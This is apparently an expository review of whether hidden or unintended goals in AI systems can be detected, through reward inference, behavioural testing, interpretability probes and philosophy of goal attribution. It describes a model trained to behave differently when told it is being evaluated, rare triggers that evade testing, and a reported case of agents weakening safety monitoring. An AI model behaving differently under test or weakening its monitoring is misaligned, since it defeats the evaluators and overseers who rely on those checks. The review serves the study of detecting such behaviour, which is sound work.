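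For example, suppose a mouse moves between two squares and chooses the right-hand one with probability 0.8, wherever it is standing. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. If v is 0 on both squares, the formula gives a mouse that likes going right, with a reward 1.39 higher than for going left. If v is 4 on the right-hand square and 0 on the left, the reward for going right is 0.61 lower than for going left, but the mouse gets 4 more for each step it begins on the right-hand square. This second mouse dislikes going right and does it for the later reward. Both mice have the same policy, so the policy alone can't show how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from later reward.

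Observing behaviour under a second discount factor can show which goal a system has. If both mice stopped caring about the future (γ = 0), the first would still go right 80% of the time and the second only 35%. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies with the same reward function but different discount factors, or sufficiently different dynamics, determine the reward up to an added constant. One can check whether two environments differ enough by analysing a system of linear equations.

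Amin and Singh assume that agents always act optimally and that the experimenter can design their environments. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on the way. New walls then put x eleven steps away and y four steps away, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

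An experimenter who can connect the states in any way needs few experiments to estimate how much an agent values each one. The first experiments offer choices between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, to find the best state and the worst. The rest offer a choice between each remaining state and a lottery over those two, with the odds adjusted until the agent is nearly indifferent. One environment can hold a separate choice for every state, so each experiment can test many states at once. With 1,024 states, it takes 10 experiments to find the best, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place all the others within 1% of the scale from worst to best.

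The results are much worse with a single fixed environment. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10-by-10 grid with rewards of up to 10, and tried over a thousand combinations of maze and method. Even with the best combination, the estimated reward for some square was off by more than 5 on average.

An inferred reward may also fail to carry over to a new environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that wherever the dynamics change, the inferred reward can imply any values for the actions there. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends as well as on the action. For example, when the mouse on the ice aims right, it lands on the right with probability 0.75 and slips to the left otherwise. A reward of 1 wherever it lands averages 1, and so does a reward of 0 for landing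 on the right and 4 for slipping left. The mouse's behaviour on this ice can't distinguish the two. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times out of four, aiming right is worth 1 under the first reward and 3 under the second.

Later research has looked for environments that avoid this. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same kinds of square but different layouts. A reward learnt in the first grid works in both, but one learnt in the second may fail in the first. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a reward can transfer even when observers can't fully identify it, provided the transition probabilities of the observed environments are linearly independent.

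Skalse and colleagues stress that the exact reward function is not needed if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Similarly, to rule out a hidden objective, it would be enough to show that every goal compatible with the observations produces acceptable behaviour wherever the system will run. The positive results come closest to this, but they assume that the observer has the right model of the agent's errors and knows its policy in every state, and that the reward function stays the same across environments. If a network has a trigger, the observer may not know its policy in every state, because the trigger may never have appeared in the observations.

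### A coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin and ran to the end had trained only on levels where the same moves would both get the coin and reach the end. They still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often.

The remedy, as Amin and Singh recommend, is to observe or train the agent where the candidate goals conflict. As in the cheese mazes, the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. Even then, the behaviour did not show whether an agent's goal was to reach the end or to get the coin, which it would then have recognised only by its usual position.

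Similar failures soon turned up in language models. In 2022 Shah and other DeepMind researchers gave the company's Gopher model examples of sums in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before answering. When they then gave it a sum without unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask a question first, whether or not it needed information. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys may be a more recent case. Neither model hid anything, and a single well-chosen test exposed the problem in each.

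### Systems that pass the same tests

A system that can recognise tests is harder to expose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls two hypotheses about a system normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same results in every test that the evaluators run. A hypothesis here is a complete account of how the system behaves in all situations, for instance because of some internal objective. The main theorem can be put like this:

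Suppose evaluators see a system in only a limited set of interactions, and its behaviour can depend on signals that accompany testing. If two hypotheses about its goal imply the same policy in those interactions but different policies elsewhere, no test based on those interactions can tell them apart.

In the proof, the probability of each possible test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's responses. These probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so any verdict based on the records is equally likely either way, and more tests of the same kind don't help. The result follows almost directly from the third assumption, which is that the system behaves the same under both hypotheses in every situation tested. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, and its importance depends on whether real networks can satisfy the assumptions.

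In one simulation, two agents perform almost identically in testing but very differently in deployment. Each has to cross a grid with deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it when it sees enough guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs under test conditions, the first failed in 0.009% and the second in 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

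Santos-Grueiro also derives an upper limit on this divergence. Let I be the information, in nats, that the system's inputs carry about whether it is being tested, when testing and deployment are equally likely. The probability of any behaviour then differs between testing and deployment by at most √(2I). If the guardrails are the only clue, I is 0.22 and the limit is 66 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of about 48. Reducing I to 0.005 would lower the limit to 10 points. Making tests realistic is therefore a partial remedy, but someone has to measure how much information the inputs carry, and a capable model may notice clues that evaluators overlook.

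Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only when an input contains a rare trigger. If one test input in 10,000 contains the trigger, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when a trigger is rare in testing but common in deployment, an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk without running enough tests to expect the trigger to appear many times.

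To show that a real language model can satisfy the assumptions, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with public weights, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a "refuse" label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated, and a "comply" label when told that it was deployed. On new prompts that kept the original wording of these statements, it chose the right label every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the statements, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and produced no valid label in about two thirds. It output "comply" only once, although half of the reworded statements indicated deployment. A tester who reworded the tests would therefore have seen that something was wrong but would not have discovered the second policy.

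Santos-Grueiro takes the ease of this training as evidence that a network's preference for simple solutions won't rule out such policies. But the training rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to behave differently under test, not that ordinary training would teach it to. *Norms at a Price* (2026) gives a reason it might. Training that scores behaviour can reward only the behaviour it scores, so it favours systems that comply when evaluated. The paper recommends removing forbidden options from the system's architecture and treating improved compliance as "better passing" until evaluators can rule out that the model recognises the tests.

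These limits depend on what the observer can see, whereas the computational limits in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) remain even when a checker can read the whole program. Two networks that give the same answers in every test may still compute them differently. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes recording internal activations as well as outputs, but does not claim that current tools can interpret those activations well enough to provide a guarantee.

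## Can a goal be found inside a neural network?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to evaluators who see only behaviour. An evaluator who can also read a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, might hope to find the goal itself. This assumes that a goal is a part or process inside the network rather than a pattern in its behaviour. If so, two networks could behave identically even though only one of them has a goal.

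The best-known definition of this kind comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective it represents. They call a trained network that does this a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. Any system arguably has a behavioural objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour, but only a mesa-optimiser has a mesa-objective. Under this definition, unlike the causal one, a frozen policy can have a goal, because a network can run a new search each time it acts even if its weights never change.

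The corridor mouse could work in two ways. The first version gives the step towards the cheese a score of +1 and the step away from it −1, then takes the step with the higher score. The second follows two fixed rules, "cheese on the left, step left" and "cheese on the right, step right". Both always get the cheese and have a MEG of 0.69, but only the first is an optimiser. Swapping its two scores would make it avoid cheese, whereas the second has no scores to swap, so reversing its behaviour would mean rewriting both rules.

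### Pursuing an outcome without representing it

The second mouse pursues cheese as reliably as the first. Hubinger and colleagues describe most organisms, such as plants, in a similar way, as following heuristics that evolution selected without searching for anything themselves. The team assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is sufficient or necessary. The doubt about necessity matters more for ruling out a hidden objective, because if a network can steer towards harm by rules alone, proving that it contains no search would not show that it is safe.

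In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task. The mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that reliably finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Its goal would then depend partly on its surroundings, and its internal states would not represent cheese at all.

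### Four tests for a goal representation

Recognising a search among millions of numbers is hard, so researchers usually look for something more modest, an internal representation that does the work of a goal. There is a precedent in research on whether language models have beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for a belief: it should be accurate, fit with other beliefs, occur across subject areas and guide what the model does. Comparable tests for a goal are:

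- **It can be decoded.** A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's activations, can read it off. The probe should do much better than one trained on the raw input or on an untrained network, since otherwise the probe itself may be doing the work.
- **It is used.** The network acts differently when someone disrupts the representation.
- **Editing it redirects behaviour.** Replacing it with a representation of another goal makes the network pursue that other goal competently. Disruption alone is weaker evidence, because damage to almost any important part changes behaviour.
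- **It holds across contexts.** The same representation plays the same role in situations unlike those in which researchers found it.

### A maze network drawn to two places

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined one of the mouse networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork where the two routes divided, were correct in 82.4% of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

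About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked through them and found 11 with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The network's preferred step at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore uses these channels mostly for the position of the cheese.

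Editing these channels also redirected the mouse. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often drew it towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn and averaged the probability of the right move per step. This was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, a mouse would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits the researchers did not find.

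The channels do fairly well on the first three tests, but they represent the cheese's location. That is closer to a belief than to a goal, since a mouse that avoided cheese would need the same information. Convincing a mouse that the cheese has moved redirects it without changing what it wants. Similarly, when Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that the cheese makes to the activations, the effect was often the same as if the network had not seen the cheese. These edits did not change how later layers use the location, which is presumably where the network's attraction to cheese lies.

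The unintended goal was harder to control. The researchers constructed a similar set of changes for the top right corner. Adding these changes made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting them did not make it less likely. Someone who found this network's hidden objective this way could have strengthened it but not removed it.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Evidence of planning would come closer to the search that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of it. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the side from which the agent would next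 step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

The probes used only 32 numbers per square and did far better than probes given the raw board. The decoded moves formed routes between boxes and targets. The network extended these routes from both ends, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded routes became more accurate.

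Bush and colleagues then tried to make the agent take a longer route than it normally would. They built 200 levels with a long and a short route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a long and a short route for pushing a box. In each level, they took the directions their probes had learned and added them to the activations of one of the network's three layers. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the longer route when they added these directions and when they added random directions of similar size.

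| Layer edited | Longer walk | Longer walk, random edit | Longer push | Longer push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network makes plans and follows them. It also formed plans in levels unlike its training, such as those with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. But in every successful case the agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the edits changed its route but not its objective. The network may have no separate objective to edit. A network that only ever pursues one goal does not have to store it anywhere, because its search can start from the boxes and the targets.

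### A chess network that ignores its own solution

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with an external search program, but the network also plays well without it, choosing a move after a single pass over the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tested whether this network looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

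The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. The researchers replaced one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less the network then favoured the right move. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of 0.55. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

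Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternative lines, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

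Even when the look-ahead works, it does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final layer chose another. The look-ahead still operated in these puzzles, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer play, and 87.3% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

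This network has something like an explicit objective, a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective does not explain the network's choices. Finding an algorithm and an objective inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. A safety case that relied on a benign goal found this way would also have to show that nothing later in the network overrides it.

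### Classifiers that look for goal-directedness in general

The experiments so far looked for representations that the researchers had specified in advance. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead trained classifiers to estimate how goal-directed a system is, whatever its goal. They generated some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

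> G(π) = P(π | chosen for a reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

If both kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule turns this into c / (1 − c), where c is the probability that π was chosen for a reward. If a classifier estimates c at 0.8, the policy's score is 4. A variant of the score uses sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, because earning them tends to require planning further ahead. In decision processes with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less often.

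Xu and Rivera extended the idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained versions of it on worked maths problems, scoring some on every token (a word or piece of a word) and others on one random token per text. The two scoring methods were meant to correspond to dense and sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell the two kinds of model apart, including models trained on a different set of maths problems. It placed models scored on ten tokens between the two kinds.

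The classifier detects how a model was trained, so it measures goal-directedness only if sparse scoring makes a model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera concede that the ground truth is hard to establish. It isn't obvious why predicting one random word of a solution should teach a model to pursue a goal, and a high score would not show what the goal was.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a related objection to all such methods, which rely on a probe generalising from examples of goal-directed systems. Without an exact criterion for being directed at a goal, nobody can check whether the probe has generalised. They call the difficulty of telling one goal from a slightly different one the demarcation problem. At best, a probe trained on labelled cases learns the labeller's idea of what counts as a goal. Suppose researchers label a thousand networks as cheese-seekers or not, and the cheese is in the corner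 of every maze. The probe may learn to recognise corner-seekers instead, for the same reason that the mouse learned to seek the corner.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the networks only sorted points into two groups, the probes used weights, not activations, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes may be at fault.

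### Reading the map of a language-model agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B and uses probes in several experiments. To decode the model's internal map, the researchers trained probes to predict what each grid square contained from activations taken just before the model began to reason. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. On 11-by-11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. On average, the hidden-layer probe placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions.

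The model's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, but they fitted the real grid even better, which weakens the evidence that the model acts on the decoded map. The researchers suggest that the model represents positions only roughly, and that this information is lost when the probe has to choose one square. The moves fitted best when the researchers allowed several candidate positions, although that standard is also easier to meet.

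A second kind of probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time from activations taken after the model had reasoned, compared with 41.5% from activations taken before. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

So the model passes the first test, but not clearly the second. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in all layers at once. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where their probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model may therefore not use information at the place where a probe can decode it. As with the maze network, the probe decoded the location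 of the goal square, which the prompt had already given.

### World models without goals

A theoretical result suggests that capable agents have beliefs about the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives goals as instructions, such as "reach this state, then that one". They prove that if the agent achieves enough of these goals, its choices reveal how its environment works.

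The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which it picks. Suppose the mouse on the ice lands on the right with probability 0.75 when it aims right. An experimenter tells it to aim right 100 times and, before it starts, to commit to landing on the right either at most k times or more than k times. A competent mouse chooses "more" when k is 60 and "at most" when k is 80. It switches at 75, so the experimenter can infer the probability of 0.75 without watching where the mouse lands.

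Let P be the true probability of some result of an action, and P̂ the estimate. If the agent handles goals with up to n stages, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then

> |P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.065. With goals a hundred times as long, the error is at most about 0.006. The theorem does not cover agents that are competent only at immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing useful about the probabilities from such agents' choices, because the agents only need to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work.

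The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. Its proof for agents that sometimes act at random requires δ below one half and gives a less accurate estimate. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

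The implication for safety is that a sufficiently general agent must know what its actions bring about, at least for common outcomes. The theorem doesn't reveal the agent's own goal, because it takes goals as given. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the theorem derives a world model from a policy and the goals the agent has been told to pursue. Two agents could therefore yield the same world model even if one pursues something else whenever it has no instructions. The theorem also allows an agent to fail some of the time, whether by accident or on purpose.

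### What gives an internal state its meaning?

A probe's result also has to be interpreted. Friedman and Duede describe a network trained on the board game Othello, where probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the squares as black or white, or as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A probe for "true" statements might instead be detecting statements that experts widely believe, because the two overlap almost completely in the training data. One such probe failed when researchers tested it on negated sentences.

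Friedman and Duede argue that only behaviour across varied situations can settle such questions. Their main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. Both states guide action and show up in many subject areas, so a probe could easily fail to distinguish them. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. Similarly, the 11 channels in the maze network might represent cheese, yellow things or whatever ended episodes in training, and to find out, someone has to put other yellow things in the maze.

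This seems to lead back to the problem that behaviour fits many goals, but evidence from behaviour and evidence from inside the network can each partly make up for what the other lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three mice that behave identically in every maze. One seeks cheese, one hates cheese but chooses badly, and one follows a fixed rule. If researchers could find the scores for different options inside a mouse and see whether it picks the highest, picks the lowest or never uses them, they could tell the three apart. Friedman and Duede accept that such work is valuable and object only to relying on it alone. There is a separate dispute about whether there is any fact about the goal for the combined evidence to reveal.

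### If researchers find no goal

Failing to find a goal representation is weak evidence that a network has no goal. The network may pursue an outcome by rules alone, or its objective may be built into its search without being stored anywhere. Even a represented goal is easy to miss. Mini and colleagues knew that their network sought cheese, but still appear to have found only some of the circuits responsible.

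Probes also detect only what researchers train them to detect. The map probes for GPT-OSS-20B had categories for the agent, the goal, walls and open squares, but none for keys. Only the behavioural tests revealed the model's tendency to move towards keys, and only because someone had thought to put keys in the grid. A goal that depends on a trigger is harder still to detect, since the relevant activations may appear only when the trigger does. The weights that produce those activations are always present, but to rule out a goal from the weights, researchers would have to account for everything the network computes. They don't have a full account even of Leela's look-ahead, which they know exists.

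A failed search for a hidden goal is stronger evidence that there is none if the method usually finds goals that do exist. Audits of models with planted objectives try to measure how often a method finds them. Suppose a method finds 60% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If one network in ten has a hidden goal, a network in which the method finds nothing still has about a 4% chance of having one. This estimate assumes that the 60% rate also holds for goals that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to find than planted ones.

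## Is having a goal a fact about the system or about how it is described?

An estimate of how many hidden goals an audit misses makes sense only if a network either has a given goal or doesn't. Some philosophers reject this assumption. Interpretationists hold that a system has a goal if attributing that goal explains its behaviour well, and several different goals may explain it equally well. Representationalists hold that a goal is a state inside the system that represents an outcome and helps to bring it about. If interpretationists are right, the claim "this network has no unintended goal" is incomplete until someone specifies how to describe the network.

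### Goals as patterns that help prediction

Dennett set out the intentional stance in the essay "True Believers" (1981). To use it, we work out what a system in a given position ought to believe and want, then predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claimed that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. A lectern doesn't meet this standard, because saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing we didn't already know.

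Dennett argued that goals are more than a convenience for observers who can't do the physics. Describing a system by its goals captures a regularity that exists whether or not anyone notices it. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords as the broker ordered shares by telephone. They would still miss that countless other movements and sounds would have had the same effect on the market.

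In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained what makes such a regularity real. Data contain a pattern if some description of them, including any corrections it needs, is shorter than a list of every item. Suppose a picture of 900 black and white dots shows stripes, but a random tenth of the dots have the wrong colour. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes might take 20 bits and correcting the errors another 422, so the stripes are real. If half the dots were wrong, the corrections alone would take 900 bits and there would be no pattern.

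By this standard, two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices. One observer attributes to it a simple goal that takes 20 bits to state and gets 10% of the choices wrong. Correcting those errors takes another 469 bits. A second observer attributes an elaborate goal that takes 203 bits to state and gets only 5% wrong, which takes 286 bits to correct. Both descriptions total 489 bits. Dennett accepted that in such a case there may be no deeper fact about which observer is right. But an auditor would want to know about the elaborate goal, because it explains at least 50 choices that count as mistakes under the simple one.

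### The choices behind a verdict of agency

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and others, generalises the point. It takes four properties that an agent is supposed to have and argues that checking for any of them requires first making a choice. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

An agent must be an individual, so someone has to decide where it ends and its environment begins. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. With a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole program, including its random number generator, or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers belong to the environment. The choice of boundary can change which policy is optimal.

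An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Whether a system counts as the source depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

An agent must have a goal, and the observer needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without one, the observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of setting it to 20°C, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Compression and predictive usefulness are two principles the observer could use.

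Finally, an agent must adapt, and the observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The corridor mouse adapts if taking different steps is enough, but not if it has to follow a different rule.

The paper's argument is purely philosophical, and it leaves a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work. It also calls the choices arbitrary, but its examples don't show this, because one choice may be better than another for a given purpose. For example, a developer who deploys a network with a memory and a web browser has good reason to draw the boundary around all three. The boundary also seems to be a special case, because "Is the person an agent?" and "Is the person with the stick an agent?" are questions about different systems, and each could have a definite answer. The paper accepts that individuality may differ from the other properties, but says its conclusion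 doesn't rest on individuality alone.

### How specific is a goal?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that any goal can be made more specific. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it still go for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow? Would legally owning the cheese satisfy it? Rajcic and Søgaard treat a goal as a list of propositions the system is trying to make true. They argue that unless someone defines the goals precisely, which they consider highly impractical, there is no general way to tell whether a system is directed at a given list or at that list plus one more proposition.

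In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said this might be benign over-persistence. The goals "finish the task" and "finish the task unobserved" could both describe such behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard draw on Dennett's view to argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. On that view, several attributions of a goal can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. A score for goal-directedness therefore describes how well a system fits a particular modelling framework, not an underlying property of the system.

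Specificity is a real problem, but it doesn't establish this conclusion by itself. A test can separate two versions of a goal if they predict different behaviour in some situation, and a safety case has little need to separate versions that predict the same behaviour everywhere. The practical difficulty is the number of versions, which is about 3.5 billion if there are 20 possible conditions and a goal may require, forbid or ignore each one. How well a system fits a stated model can also be an objective fact.

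Rajcic and Søgaard still accept the existing measures as tools for suitable settings, provided that researchers make the assumptions explicit. For safety, they would rather observe systems in realistic simulations, without assuming that the systems have goals. They concede that such simulations may become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents.

### Interpretations that fit a machine exactly

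Dennett's test compares how well different descriptions predict. A stricter test asks whether we can consistently treat a system's internal states as beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start with a machine, which is a set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. An interpretation assigns a belief to each state, meaning a probability for each hypothesis h about something hidden. It also includes a model φ of how likely each input is under each hypothesis. Suppose input s moves the machine from state y to state y′. The interpretation is consistent if the new belief always follows from the old one by Bayes' rule:

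> ψ(h | y′) = φ(s | h) · ψ(h | y) / Σ_k φ(s | k) · ψ(k | y)

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability of h that the interpretation assigns to state y, and the sum runs over all hypotheses k.

One of their machines counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. If both counts start at 1, they are 3 and 1 after two heads. We can interpret the machine as estimating the bias of a coin it initially knew nothing about, in which case it gives the next toss a 0.75 chance of heads. We can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. The odds are then 9 to 1 for the first coin, and the chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. After 12 heads and 10 tails, the chance of heads is 0.54 under the first interpretation and 0.70 under the second. Both interpretations are consistent after every sequence of tosses.

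Whether an interpretation is consistent has a definite answer, which depends only on how the machine works. The consistency requirement can rule out all but trivial interpretations, as it does when a machine has finitely many states and any input can take it from any state to any other. But when several interpretations fit, examining the machine can't show which is correct. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions, could show this.

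Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, attribute goals to a machine as well as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. A machine can be interpreted as solving one if its attributed beliefs follow Bayes' rule and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. The rewards that determine which action is best are part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them. The beliefs must be consistent but don't have to be true, because an agent can reason well from a wrong model of its surroundings.

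Opposite goals can therefore fit the same machine. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese but smells it, sometimes from the left and sometimes from the right. It keeps a tally of whiffs from the right minus whiffs from the left, and faces right when the tally is positive. The table gives two interpretations of the mouse when the tally is 2.

| | Likes cheese | Dislikes cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed source of whiffs | the cheese's side, 75% of the time | the opposite side, 75% of the time |
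| Belief | cheese is on the right, 90% | cheese is on the left, 90% |
| Goal | face the cheese | face away from the cheese |
| Best action | face right | face right |

Armstrong and Mindermann obtained opposite goals by assuming bad planning in one interpretation. Here the mouse plans perfectly in both interpretations, and a difference in belief makes up for the difference in goal. In general, several interpretations fit whenever a change in the attributed beliefs can make up for a change in the attributed goal. Requiring the beliefs to match the real environment would exclude the interpretation in which the mouse dislikes cheese, if the whiffs really do come mostly from the cheese's side. But it would also exclude every system that is mistaken about its surroundings, as a network may be after it leaves its training environment.

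Beliefs and goals can be hard to separate even when the agent makes no mistake. McGregor and colleagues consider an agent that needs to succeed only once and never learns whether it has. Suppose it has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters situation X, where only action A would bring another success. If it fails, it enters situation Y, where only action B succeeds. The agent can't tell X from Y, but it should choose B, because a second success is worth nothing. We can describe it as believing that it is in Y, or equally as believing that it is probably in X and has nothing left to gain there.

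Even very simple devices can be interpreted as having beliefs and goals. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) let an observer choose which joint states of a system and its environment count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is some set of good joint states that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment and acting to keep its goal satisfied.

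A thermostat shows how the construction works. Suppose it turns the heater off when the room reaches 22°C and on when the room falls to 19°C, and the temperature changes one degree at a time. The room is then at 19, 20 or 21 degrees while the heater is on, and at 20, 21 or 22 while it is off. We can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22.

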